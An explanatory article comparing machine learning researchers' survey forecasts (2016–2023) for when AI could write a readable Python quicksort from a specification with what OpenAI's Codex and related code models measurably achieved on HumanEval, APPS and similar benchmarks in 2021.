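# When researchers expected AI to write code from specifications, and when it did

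## What did the surveys ask about AI writing code, and how did answers become dates?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asks machine learning researchers to estimate when AI will be able to do particular things, such as fold laundry, win a mathematics contest or write a hit song. AI Impacts, a research group, ran it with academic collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Every round asked when AI would be able to write a short, readable Python program for a simple algorithm, given a specification and some examples.

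Something close to this happened between survey rounds. In July 2021 the AI company OpenAI described Codex, a language model (a program that learns to continue text) further trained on public code, which could turn a short description of a function into working Python. People can therefore now check the 2016 forecasts, while the researchers who answered later could already have read about such a system. How early or late the forecasts look depends on the exact wording of the item and on the arithmetic that turns the researchers' answers into the single year people usually quote.

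### Who answered

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 round, which surveyed researchers who had published the year before at NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. For 2022 the team used the same two conferences (NIPS had become NeurIPS) but wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published there, because they were sharing the address list with another survey. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses, some of them partial. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the far bigger 2023 round, for which the team added four more venues and offered each participant $50.

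| Round | Whom the team invited | People contacted | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML in 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| June–August 2022 | A random half of authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | Authors in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |

Most of the people contacted did not reply, so it matters whether those who did were unusual. In 2023 Grace and colleagues compared samples of both groups and found that people in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to answer. The shortage of people from industry is a slight problem for the coding question, because a company built Codex and the people closest to such work were probably underrepresented. However,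 most of the traits the team checked had no significant link to when people expected human-level AI.

The 2023 survey also added four venues, but this seems not to have spoiled the comparison with earlier rounds here. On the Python item, the forecasts of people from the old and new venues differed by about 0.4 years.

### The wording of the Python milestone

In AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the task is to "write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort". The system must produce a program that sorts lists, not just sort them itself. The system is "given only" a definition of a sorted list, plus a few example lists "undergoing sorting by quicksort". AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire and the list of milestones for 2023 use the same text.

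Quicksort is a method for sorting a list. The computer scientist Tony Hoare published it in 1961, and most programming students learn it early. To sort the list 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, the program picks one number as the pivot, say the 3 at the front. It moves the smaller numbers (1, 2) to the left of the pivot and the larger ones (5, 4) to the right, then does the same to each side. On the left, the pivot is 1 and the 2 stays to its right. On the right, the pivot is 5 and the 4 moves to its left. The list is now 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. A compact Python version takes fewer than ten lines because the function calls itself on the two shorter lists.

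Each of the three adjectives rules something out:

- **Efficient** excludes slow methods. Comparing every number with every other takes time that grows with the square of the list's length, whereas quicksort's typical running time grows only a little faster than the length itself.
- **Concise** excludes sprawl, such as a program that handles hundreds of cases one by one.
- **Human-readable** excludes code that works but that no programmer could follow.

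The adjectives also conflict slightly. The shortest Python quicksort builds new lists at every step, so it uses more memory than a longer version that swaps numbers in place.

The clarification about writing code was needed in 2016 because researchers were then training neural networks to carry out algorithms themselves. The item just before the Python one asked when a system would learn to sort lists much longer than any it had trained on. Networks called Neural GPUs could already generalize in this way for addition. A network that sorts takes in a jumbled list and puts out an ordered one, but its method exists only as numerical weights. For the Python milestone, the system has to output the program, which a person can read, check and run elsewhere.

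Summaries tend to omit the restriction on inputs, but it makes the task odder than it first appears. Any sorting method would satisfy a specification of a sorted list, including Python's built-in sorting command. Only the examples point to quicksort. Lists "undergoing" sorting presumably show the intermediate stages, so the system would have to infer the method from those stages and then write the code for it. Read literally, this is harder than responding to a request for quicksort by name, because the name is not among the inputs.

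"Given only" is also ambiguous. It might describe what the system receives during the task, or it might also restrict the system's training data. The second reading would disqualify a model trained on thousands of quicksort programs. The item on recognising an object from a single picture explicitly allows training on pictures of other objects, and the item on playing an unfamiliar computer game allows training on other games. The Python item has no such provision, and nothing else in the questionnaire shows which reading was intended.

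The coding task also has no pass mark. Several other tasks set a human standard, such as the median clothing store employee for laundry. The coding task includes only one example algorithm and doesn't specify a success rate or a limit on the number of attempts.

### What "feasible" means

Respondents forecast when such a system would be "feasible", which the questionnaire defined as the point when at least one of the labs with the most resources could build it in under a year if it chose to. Respondents were told to ignore whether any lab would choose to, so their answers are not forecasts of when a lab would announce one.

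This definition dates a milestone earlier than its first public appearance. If a lab shows a working system in July, then ten or eleven months earlier it could already have finished the job in less than a year, because it did. In the survey's sense, the task was therefore feasible up to a year before the demonstration, and possibly longer if no lab had tried. A publication date is only the latest date at which the milestone can have become feasible, so comparing a forecast with a publication date understates, by as much as a year, how far ahead of the forecast the technology came.

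### Two ways of asking

The team wrote every timing question in two forms and randomly assigned each respondent to one form for the whole survey. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents estimated how many years it would take for the task to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years framing, they estimated how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, each person supplied three pairs of a year and a probability.

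People generally give later forecasts when asked for the chance of something by a given date than when asked for the date that goes with a given chance, even though the two forms are logically equivalent, since both pick out points on the same curve of rising probability. The clearest case is the survey's question about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the middle answer for a 50% chance was 40 years, but the other group's middle answer for the chance within 40 years was 30%. In 2023 there was still a gap, with the fixed-years group putting the 50% date 34 years away and the fixed-probabilities group putting it 17 years away.

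The effect varies in size. In 2016, both groups' median answers gave the Python milestone a 50% chance of being reached within ten years, and they differed only over longer periods.

Nobody knows which form of the question produces better forecasts. Grace and colleagues searched the forecasting literature in 2016, found no clear guidance, and averaged over the two forms. That is reasonable without better evidence, but it makes the quoted date for any task depend partly on how many people received each form.

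### From three answers to one date

One group gave years and the other gave probabilities, so their answers couldn't be averaged directly. The team first turned each person's three year-and-probability pairs into a curve that gives a probability for every year, then averaged the curves.

The curve they chose is the cumulative gamma distribution, a standard shape for waiting times. It starts at zero, rises, and levels off towards 100%:

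F(t) = 1/(Γ(k) θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

Here t is the number of years from the survey, and F(t) is the probability that the task is feasible by then. k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%.

Take a respondent in the fixed-probabilities framing who answers 3, 10 and 20 years. The fitting procedure looks for the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

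(F(3) − 0.1)² + (F(10) − 0.5)² + (F(20) − 0.9)²

The best-fitting curve has k of about 2.3 and θ of about 4.9 years. It gives 8% at three years, 52% at ten and 88% at twenty, and crosses 50% after about 9.7 years. These values are close to the respondent's answers but not identical, because a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers and cannot in general pass through three points.

The misfit hardly matters in this example, but it is severe in others. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the 2023 fits and found one person who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. Yet when he used curves that matched every answer exactly, the averages for the survey's broadest questions barely changed. The choice of curve is therefore hard to defend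 in principle, but it probably has little effect on the quoted dates.

The gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, so it cannot represent a task that is already feasible. This matters for the later rounds because a respondent who believed that AI could already write quicksort in 2022 would still have contributed a future date, if only a near one.

Once everyone has a curve, the team averages the curves' probabilities for each future year. The result is a new curve, the aggregate forecast, and people usually quote the year in which it reaches 50%. Averaging the years directly would not work, because some people answer "never", which the team recorded in 2023 as 100,000,000 years. Such answers inflate the mean. Adamczewski shows that for the automation of all human occupations, the mean answer for a 50% chance was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

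### Why the quoted date is not the middle answer

It is tempting to read the aggregate's 50% year as the view of the typical respondent. It can be quite different. Suppose three people answer the Python question as follows:

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Fitted probability at seven years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 99% |
| Ben | 3 years | 10 years | 20 years | 33% |
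| Chloe | 5 years | 12 years | 25 years | 22% |

The raw median, the middle of the three answers for a 50% chance, is Ben's ten years. But the average of the three probabilities is already 51% at seven years, so the aggregate crosses 50% just before then. Ana's confidence makes the date more than three years earlier, although two of the three people think the task will more likely than not take longer than seven years. A very pessimistic respondent can likewise make the date later.

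This happened with the real answers in 2016, when the raw median for the Python milestone was ten years in both framings but the aggregate was 8.2. The published table confusingly heads its column of aggregate dates "median". AI Impacts later explained that the word refers to the 50% point of the averaged curve, not the middle respondent's answer.

Both numbers are valid. The raw median is closer to what people wrote down, and a few extreme answers cannot shift it much. The aggregate uses all three of each person's answers and combines both framings, which a raw median cannot do. Adamczewski prefers the median of the fitted curves to their mean. He rates the numerical effect of that change as high but has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

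### How few people answered this item

Far fewer people forecast the Python dates than the surveys' total sample sizes suggest. To keep the survey short, the team gave each person four random tasks from a list, which had 32 tasks in 2016 and 39 by 2023. Only 36 of the 352 respondents in 2016 gave a forecast for the Python milestone. The team split people evenly between the two framings, so each raw median from that year is based on roughly eighteen people's forecasts, and the published table gives no margin of error for the item. In 2022, four tasks each from a list of 32 would yield at most about 90 forecasts per task. The number reached about 250 per task only in 2023, two years after Codex.

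## What dates did researchers give for the Python milestone?

Combined in the surveys' usual way, researchers' answers in 2016 gave the Python milestone a 50% chance of being reached by August 2024. The 50% date was about 2027 in the 2022 survey and about 2025 in the 2023 survey. Another team asked about the milestone in 2019, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 50% date of 2027 or 2028 from that survey, depending on how the answers are combined.

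The date researchers predicted for the Python milestone shifted by about three years but ended close to where it began, while the expected wait fell from eight years to about two.

| Survey | Statistic | People | Answer | Calendar date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Aggregate forecast, 50% year | 36 | 8.2 years | August 2024 |
| 2016 | Raw medians for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 17 | 3, 10 and 20 years | 2019, 2026, 2036 |
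| 2016 | Raw medians for the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years | 19 | 50%, 79% and 90% | 2026, 2036, 2066 |
| 2016 | 50% year, median-parameters method | 36 | 15 years | 2031 |
| 2019 | Aggregate in the surveys' usual way, 50% year | 34 | about 8 years | 2027 |
| 2019 | 50% year, median-parameters method | 34 | about 8.5 years | 2028 |
| 2019 | Raw medians for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 11 | 5, 10 and 15 years | 2024, 2029, 2034 |
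| 2019 | Raw medians for the chance within 1, 5 and 10 years | 23 | 8%, 40% and 70% | 2020, 2024, 2029 |
| 2022 | Aggregate forecast, 50% year, read off a chart | at most about 90 | about 5 years | about 2027 |
| 2022 | Another quoted date, statistic unclear | unclear | about 3 years | 2025 |
| 2023 | Aggregate forecast, 50% year, read off a chart | about 250 | about 2 years | about 2025 |

### How much the 2016 respondents disagreed

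The 2016 respondents disagreed widely on the date. Of the 17 who gave years, one expected a 50% chance of reaching the milestone after one year and another after 25. The middle half of the answers ranged from 5 to 15 years. For a 90% chance, the answers ranged from 2 to 50 years.

The 19 people who gave probabilities were at least as divided. Their estimates of the chance that the task would be feasible within ten years ranged from 0% to 100%, and the middle half fell between 10% and 80%.

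Seventeen answers are also weak evidence about the field as a whole. If the respondents were a random sample of machine learning researchers, the 95% confidence interval for the median of all researchers would run from the fifth-lowest answer, 5 years (2021), to the fifth-highest, 15 years (2031).

The choice of method adds further uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues took the median shape (k) and median stretch (θ) of the same 36 people's gamma curves and drew a single curve from them. This median-parameters curve crosses 50% in mid-2031. When they instead averaged the 36 curves, as the original analysis did, they got late 2024, which matches the published 8.2 years.

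They preferred the new procedure because earlier research suggested that it produces more accurate forecasts and is less affected by a few extreme answers. For the Python milestone, though, 2031 is hard to accept as the typical view. The median answer in both groups put the 50% point at ten years, but the new curve puts it at fifteen. The curve combines the median shape and the median stretch, which can come from different people, so it may not resemble anyone's forecast.

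### What program-writing systems could do in 2016

Whether ten years was a reasonable guess depends on what machines could do at the time. The survey's own notes on the neighbouring sorting task give part of the picture. Besides Neural GPUs, Grace and colleagues described two kinds of neural network that researchers had tried on sorting:

- Neural Turing Machines, which have an external memory, had not managed to sort lists much longer than those in training.
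- Neural Programmer-Interpreters had managed it, but only by training on stack traces, which are step-by-step records of a program as it runs. The notes point out that such traces contain a lot of information about the form of the solution.

Stack traces resemble the example lists in the Python milestone, which also seem to show intermediate steps. By mid-2016, a network could already learn a sorting procedure from a trace but could not write it as a program.

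The respondents seem to have thought that writing the program would take somewhat longer. Their aggregate forecast for a network that learns to sort without seeing the form of the solution was 6.2 years, two years sooner than for the Python code. (Different random groups answered the two questions, so the gap is only a rough guide.)

Other researchers were working on systems that did output programs. Their field, program synthesis, was decades old, and its basic method was to search through possible programs for one that fits a specification or a set of examples. This search is hard because there are so many candidates. A short Python quicksort contains about 60 words and symbols, and with 50 options at each position, there would be about 10¹⁰² possible texts. Python's grammar excludes nearly all of them, but far too many remain to try one by one.

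Synthesis tools therefore worked in tiny languages, each designed for one kind of job. The best-known example was Flash Fill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013. A user types one or two examples, such as "A. Lovelace" next to "Ada Lovelace", and the tool finds a small text-editing program that makes the same change in the rest of the column. Later in 2016, after the survey had closed, researchers at Microsoft and the University of Cambridge described DeepCoder, which used a neural network to guide the search for a program. Its programs were only a few instructions long, and its language had a built-in instruction for sorting.

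In 2015 Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, tried an approach similar to the one that eventually worked. He trained a network to continue the source code of the Linux operating system one character at a time. The output looked like real code, with comments and indentation, but it used variables it had never defined and did nothing useful.

In 2016, some systems wrote correct but very small programs, and others wrote fluent code that didn't work. No system came close to turning a specification into readable, general-purpose Python. A guess of ten years therefore looks sensible, while a guess of one or two years was bold.

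The respondents regarded the task as moderately difficult compared with the others. Ten of the 32 tasks had earlier aggregate dates, including folding laundry (5.6 years) and beating the best players at the strategy game StarCraft II (6 years). Telephone banking tied with Python at 8.2 years, and writing a good high-school history essay came later, at 9.6 years.

### The 2019 survey asked new people

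Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the old answers and also ran a new survey. In September and October 2019 they wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and in March 2020 they sent a corrected version because a technical error had dropped some questions. They received 524 responses, 296 of them with usable forecasts. Each person forecast three milestones, and 34 people were given the Python one.

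Both surveys described the task in almost the same words, but respondents in 2016 forecast when it would be feasible, while those in 2019 forecast when somebody would have "achieved and made public" such a system. The team made the change so that the forecasts would be easier to check. It should make the forecast dates later, since a system must be feasible before anyone can announce it. If the 2019 respondents still gave an earlier date, that would be good evidence of growing optimism, whereas a later date might only reflect the stricter wording.

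For the Python milestone, the direction of the change depends on the method:

| Method | 2016 answers | 2019 answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median parameters | 2031.4 | 2028.3 | 3.1 years earlier |
| Average of the curves | 2024.7 | 2027.6 | 2.9 years later |

The team's tests used the median-parameters curves and found no significant difference between the two years for this item (p = 0.47 on one test and 0.59 on another). With about 35 people in each group, the tests would have detected only a very large shift.

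The choice of method also affects the paper's broader finding. Using the median-parameters method, Zhang and colleagues report that researchers gave earlier dates in 2019 than in 2016 for 13 of the 18 repeated milestones. In the supplementary results, which average the curves as the 2016 team did, only 7 of the 18 moved earlier. This weakens the claim that researchers had become more optimistic about near-term milestones, although a few shifts are large under both methods, such as those for the Putnam mathematics competition and for writing a bestselling novel.

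The team also resurveyed the people who had answered in 2016. Six of them forecast the Python milestone both times, and their answers are the only direct evidence of whether individuals changed their minds about it. Six people are too few to support a conclusion. The median-parameters method moves their combined date earlier, from 2029.3 to 2028.5, while averaging their curves moves it later, from 2024.6 to 2026.8.

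The paper is dated June 2022, almost a year after OpenAI described Codex, but it does not list the Python milestone among the 2016 milestones that AI had achieved by the start of 2022. It lists only two, playing Atari games and winning at poker.

### Which 2022 date is which

Sources differ on the date forecast in the 2022 survey. The writer Scott Alexander lists 2025 in a table of the forecasts, while 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, gives about 2027, based on a published chart.

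The later date is the aggregate forecast. The chart that Grace and colleagues published for 2022 marks the aggregate's 50% year for each task.

Another of their charts indirectly supports 2027 as the 2022 forecast. It ranks the milestones by how much earlier their predicted dates became between the 2022 and 2023 forecasts. Python is fifth among the nearer-term milestones, behind bestselling fiction, translating a newly discovered language, retail sales work and the Putnam competition. The 2023 forecast for Python was about 2025. If the 2022 aggregate had also been 2025, the date would barely have changed, and Python could not have ranked so high.

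The source of Alexander's 2025 is less clear. Small changes to the team's code and data cleaning moved some 2022 results after their first release, but the example they give, the date for machines outperforming people at every task, moved by only a year. A raw median of three years would produce 2025, and raw medians can easily differ from aggregates by that much, as they did in 2016, but this explanation is a guess. 2027 is the safer figure to compare with the other rounds because it is the same statistic.

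### The soonest task in 2023

By October 2023, the Python milestone had the earliest date of all 39 tasks, at about 2025. Grace and colleagues give no exact figure in the text, so this date comes from their chart. The high-school essay came second and the video game Angry Birds third. The team had kept every task from 2016 on the list, whether or not they thought AI had already done it.

The milestone moved from roughly a third of the way down the list in 2016 to the top in 2023, even though its aggregate date was slightly later than the original August 2024. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys.

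The move from about 2027 to about 2025 is less certain than it looks in the chart. Grace and colleagues compared the two rounds using trimmed means, which are averages that leave out the most extreme answers at both ends. For Python, the trimmed mean for a 50% chance fell by 2.5 years, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.65 to 5.69 years and a p-value of 0.077. If researchers' views had not changed, a difference at least this large would appear about 8% of the time.

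This result just misses the usual 5% threshold, but that doesn't show that opinion stayed the same. The interval includes both no change and a fall of more than five years. Forecasts for the other tasks mostly moved in the same direction. The trimmed mean fell for 27 of the 32 repeated tasks, and the p-value was below 0.05 for seven of them.

Part of the two-and-a-half-year fall comes from the time between the two surveys. The team describes its test as a comparison of the predicted time until a milestone, and the surveys were about fifteen months apart, so someone who named the same date both times would have given a wait fifteen months shorter in 2023. On that reading, the expected date for the Python milestone moved earlier by a little over one year. The test also appears to cover only the people who gave years, leaving out the half of the sample who gave probabilities, whose answers also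 went into the aggregate.

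## What could Codex do in 2021, and how was that measured?

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested whether Codex could write correct Python functions from short descriptions. Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 small problems with one attempt at each, and about 70% with 100 attempts at each. GPT-J, a freely available language model from spring 2021, solved 11.4% with one attempt, and the GPT-3 model that OpenAI used as the starting point for Codex solved none.

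### Programs from GPT-3 in 2020

In June 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a general language model that it had not trained specifically to write code. Chen and colleagues soon noticed that GPT-3 could write simple programs from a description, though they call this ability rudimentary.

Engineers at GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, remember it doing better than that. In interviews GitHub (2023) published, they recall that someone would ask every six months or so whether to attempt general code generation, and the answer was always that it was too difficult. Then they tried OpenAI's model on a set of small crowdsourced problems. It solved about half of them at first and soon solved more than 90%.

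Solving half the problems is hard to reconcile with solving none. The engineers don't say how hard the problems were or how many attempts the model had, and the rise to 90% probably reflects newer models. The zero also comes from a GPT model with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while the largest GPT-3 had 175 billion. But the largest GPT-3 also did badly in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, where Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) gave it 5,000 programming problems and it solved three. About 59% of its programs for the easiest problems contained syntax errors, such as a missing colon, which stop Python from running a program. These published tests are better evidence than an engineer's recollection three years later.

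OpenAI already had a more specialised model by then. In May 2020, at Microsoft's Build conference for developers, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, demonstrated a system that wrote code from English instructions. WIRED later described it as a language model trained further on code from GitHub to produce Python, which also roughly describes Codex. A columnist at VentureBeat (2020) found the demonstration incredible but "not terribly practical". A staged demonstration can't show how often a system fails, and the first useful measurements came a year later.

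### How OpenAI made Codex

Chen and colleagues collected their training data in May 2020 from 54 million public collections of code on GitHub. This gave them 179 gigabytes of distinct Python files, which they cut to 159 by removing files that looked machine-generated, had extremely long lines or contained few letters and digits. They then took GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters and trained them on this code for 100 billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

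This training only teaches a model to predict what comes next in a file. The model learns to write programs from descriptions because Python programmers often put a short description, called a docstring, between a function's name and its code. If the model is given the name and docstring, the most likely continuation is code that does what the docstring describes. Unlike the search-based synthesis tools of 2016, Codex wrote a program token by token and never ran it.

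Models that started from GPT learned faster than models trained on code from scratch but, to the team's surprise, ended up no better, possibly because there was so much code to train on.

Most Python on GitHub is not a tidy function with a description. It includes settings, scripts and files that just store data. The team therefore made a second version, Codex-S, by training Codex further on standalone functions with known correct solutions, which came from two places:

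- Websites for programming contests and interview practice supplied about 10,000 problems.
- Open-source projects supplied about 40,000 more. The team ran the projects' own automated tests and recorded what went into and came out of each function, which gave them both a task and a way to check it.

Codex attempted every problem 100 times. The team dropped any problem it never solved, reasoning that the description was either ambiguous or too hard.

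### What a HumanEval problem looks like

The team called its test HumanEval because people wrote all 164 problems by hand. Each prompt has a function's name, its inputs and a docstring, usually with a few sample inputs and outputs. The model writes the rest of the function, which a computer then runs on hidden tests, an average of 7.7 per problem. The function counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

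Chen and colleagues show three problems of very different difficulty:

| Task | Examples in the prompt | Chance that one attempt is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every number in a list | Two | 90% |
| Add up the odd numbers in a list's even positions | Three | 17% |
| Undo a function that rearranges text in groups of three characters | None, but the prompt includes the code of that function | 0.5% |

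The first task's docstring gives the example input [1, 2, 3] and output [2, 3, 4], and Codex solved the task with one line of code.

The format is close to the survey's "specification and examples", with the docstring as the specification. It gives more help in one way, because the function's name is often a strong hint. Its examples show only inputs and finished outputs, while the survey's examples showed lists "undergoing" sorting. The tests check only whether the code works, so its elegance doesn't affect the score.

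The team wrote new problems to guard against contamination. They knew of more than ten public GitHub collections of solutions to problems from Codeforces, a popular contest site, and a model trained on them could score well by repeating memorised solutions. But a newly written problem can still involve a common task. One HumanEval problem is to write a function that checks whether a number is prime, and GitHub must hold thousands of those. Word-for-word copying was rare, however. Chen and colleagues cite a study of Copilot, the GitHub product built on Codex, in which less than 0.1% of the generated code matched the training data.

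### Counting more than one attempt

Codex chooses each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a program that fails on one attempt and a different program that succeeds on the next. Chen and colleagues report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests.

The obvious way to measure this is to generate k programs and see whether any of them works, but the result depends heavily on luck. The team instead generated a larger number of programs, n = 200 per problem, and counted the correct ones, c. They then worked out what share of all possible groups of k programs would include a correct one:

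pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs that are all wrong. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that none of the k chosen programs is correct.

Suppose Codex writes ten programs for a problem, three are correct, and we want pass@5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five. Seven programs are wrong, so C(7, 5) = 21 of those groups have no correct program. The estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all the problems.

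A simpler formula underestimates pass@5 on average. Three of the ten programs worked, so the formula gives 0.7⁵ as the probability that five attempts all fail, and a pass@5 of 0.83. This treats the five attempts as draws with replacement from the same ten programs, so it can count one failing program twice.

The team's formula has no such bias. Let p be the true chance that one attempt is correct. The number of correct programs then follows a binomial distribution, and the average value of the fraction is:

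Σᵢ [C(n−i, k) / C(n, k)] × C(n, i) pⁱ (1−p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here i runs from 0 to n−k, because with more correct programs than that, every group of k includes at least one. The three counting terms simplify to C(n−k, i). Taking out a factor of (1−p)ᵏ leaves:

(1−p)ᵏ × Σᵢ C(n−k, i) pⁱ (1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻ⁱ

The remaining terms are the probabilities of every possible result of n−k attempts, so they sum to 1. The fraction therefore averages (1−p)ᵏ, the chance that k new attempts all fail.

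Pass@100 counts a problem as solved if any of 100 generated programs passes the hidden tests. A programmer without those tests would need another way to pick out a working program. The best method the team found was to choose the program whose tokens had the highest average probability under the model. With 100 attempts per problem from Codex-S, this method picked a correct program for 44.5% of the problems, compared with 77.5% when the hidden tests were used to choose.

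### The scores

| Model | Parameters | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 billion | 0% | – | – |
| Tabnine (free version of a code-completion product) | Not given | 2.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4% | 11.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| Codex, small | 300 million | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| Codex, largest | 12 billion | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |
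| Codex-S, largest | 12 billion | 37.7% | 59.5% | 77.5% |

Two of these numbers differ slightly from the commonly quoted ones in the paper's abstract, which are 70.2% for Codex with 100 attempts and 11.4% for GPT-J with one attempt.

Training data made more difference than size. The 300-million-parameter Codex did slightly better than GPT-J, which was twenty times as big but was trained on text that was only 8% code from GitHub.

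The average also doesn't show how much Codex's success rate varied between problems. If Codex had a 28.8% chance of solving every problem on each attempt, 100 attempts would solve practically all of them. More than a quarter remained unsolved after 100 attempts, so Codex must have been fairly reliable on some problems and had almost no chance on others.

Chen and colleagues also printed eight attempts at each of eight randomly chosen problems, using a setting that makes the programs more varied but less often correct. Only 11 of the 64 programs were correct, but five of the eight problems had at least one correct program. Three of the eight attempts at a function that checks whether a number is prime worked. Of the five that failed, four classified 1 as prime, even though the prompt included 1 as an example with the answer "False", and the other was just a note to implement the function later.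 All eight attempts failed on another problem, which asked for the product of the last digits of two numbers.

The team acknowledged that a strong student finishing an introductory computer science course should be able to solve a larger share of HumanEval than Codex, even though Codex was trained on hundreds of millions of lines of Python.

### Where Codex failed

Codex was worst at instructions with many steps. To measure this, Chen and colleagues wrote 13 simple operations on text, such as converting it to lowercase or reversing the order of the words, and combined them into increasingly long descriptions. Each extra operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three.

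Codex would show this kind of steady decline if it had only a one-in-two or one-in-three chance of handling each added step. But a programmer who can chain two of these operations, the team points out, should be able to chain any number.

Some of the failures may be partly due to ambiguous instructions. One instruction was to remove every third character, and the reference solution removes the first, fourth, seventh and so on. Removing the third, sixth, ninth and so on is at least as sensible a reading, but a program that did this would fail the tests. This ambiguity can't plausibly explain the whole decline, since most of the 13 operations are clear.

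Codex also made mistakes matching operations to variables. One prompt asked it to add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of all four numbers. Codex changed y and x correctly but did not subtract 4 from w, and it returned only z times w. In other cases it used variables or functions that did not exist.

Codex's output also depended on the quality of the code in its prompt. In another experiment, the team put three solved examples before each problem. Codex wrote worse programs when those examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the difference was larger for bigger models. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. This makes sense for a model trained to continue a file in the way it began, but it is a drawback in a programming tool, because programmers' files often contain bugs.

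### Codex as a product

On June 29, 2021, shortly before the paper came out, GitHub (2021) launched a preview of Copilot, an add-on for code editors. Copilot used a version of Codex to suggest lines or whole functions as a person typed.

GitHub's preview page for Copilot, *Your AI pair programmer*, describes a test on Python functions from open-source projects. GitHub deleted the code inside the functions and had Copilot fill it back in. Copilot got 43% right on the first try and 57% within ten tries. Both figures are higher than Codex's on HumanEval, but HumanEval is the more reliable test because Copilot's model may have seen the open-source functions in training. GitHub also warned users that Copilot did not test its suggestions and that some might not run.

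In August, OpenAI (2021) gave a limited group of outside developers access to an improved version of Codex. It could take in 14 kilobytes of Python code at a time, compared with 4 for GPT-3. It worked in more than a dozen programming languages but was still best at Python. OpenAI withdrew these models in March 2023 and reused the name in 2025 for a coding agent.

### Harder problems

Codex's HumanEval results overstate how well it could solve programming problems in general. Hendrycks and colleagues published a tougher benchmark, APPS, in May 2021. It has 10,000 problems from coding websites, at introductory, interview and competition levels. The average description is 293 words long, while many HumanEval docstrings are a sentence or two.

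The introductory problems in APPS are meant to be manageable for someone with one or two years' experience, and include tasks as simple as counting the vowels in a string. Codex solved only 4.1% of them with one attempt and 25% with 1,000 attempts. With one attempt, it solved 0.14% of the interview problems and 0.02% of the competition problems. GPT-Neo, which Hendrycks and colleagues had trained on APPS, solved 3.9% of the introductory problems.

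Part of the difference between 28.8% and 4.1% comes from the format. Most APPS problems ask for a complete program that reads input and prints an answer, while Codex had mainly learned to fill in functions. The style of the problems may matter too. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) suggests that contest problems may be hard for language models because their wording hides the algorithm needed to solve them.

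Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 programs for each APPS problem and kept only those that gave the right answers on the three worked examples in its description. With one program per problem picked from those left, Codex solved 22.8% of the introductory problems, more than five times its score with a single unfiltered attempt. This method uses no hidden information, so it is a fairer measure than pass@1,000 of what someone with plenty of computing power could have got from Codex.

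APPS also tested whether programs ran fast enough. With 1,000 attempts per problem, Codex solved 3.7% of the interview problems within the three-second time limit. The figure rises to 7.9% when it includes problems where a program gave no wrong answers but ran out of time on some tests. For more than half of the problems in this larger group, Codex found a workable method but did not produce a fast enough program.

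Scores have risen a great deal since then. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* lists a system built on GPT-4 that solved 71.1% of the introductory problems.

### Google's models and merge sort

In August 2021, Austin and colleagues at Google published results similar to Codex's from language models with up to 137 billion parameters. They had not trained the models on collections of source code, though the web pages in the training data included some code, for instance on question-and-answer sites.

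Their benchmark had 974 basic problems, each with a description about one sentence long and three tests that the model could see. The largest model wrote at least one passing program for 59.6% of the problems when it had 80 attempts at each, but only about 17% of its individual programs passed. The team wrote stricter tests for 50 problems and estimated that about 12% of the apparent solutions would fail them. One program that was supposed to recognise members of a number sequence only checked for the one member that appeared in the tests.

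The examples in the prompt helped little. The model solved only three more problems when shown three tests than when shown one, so it must have relied mostly on the description. It was also poor at following what a program does. Given a program and an input, it predicted the correct output less than 30% of the time. Both weaknesses matter for the Python milestone, where only the examples indicate that the algorithm should be quicksort.

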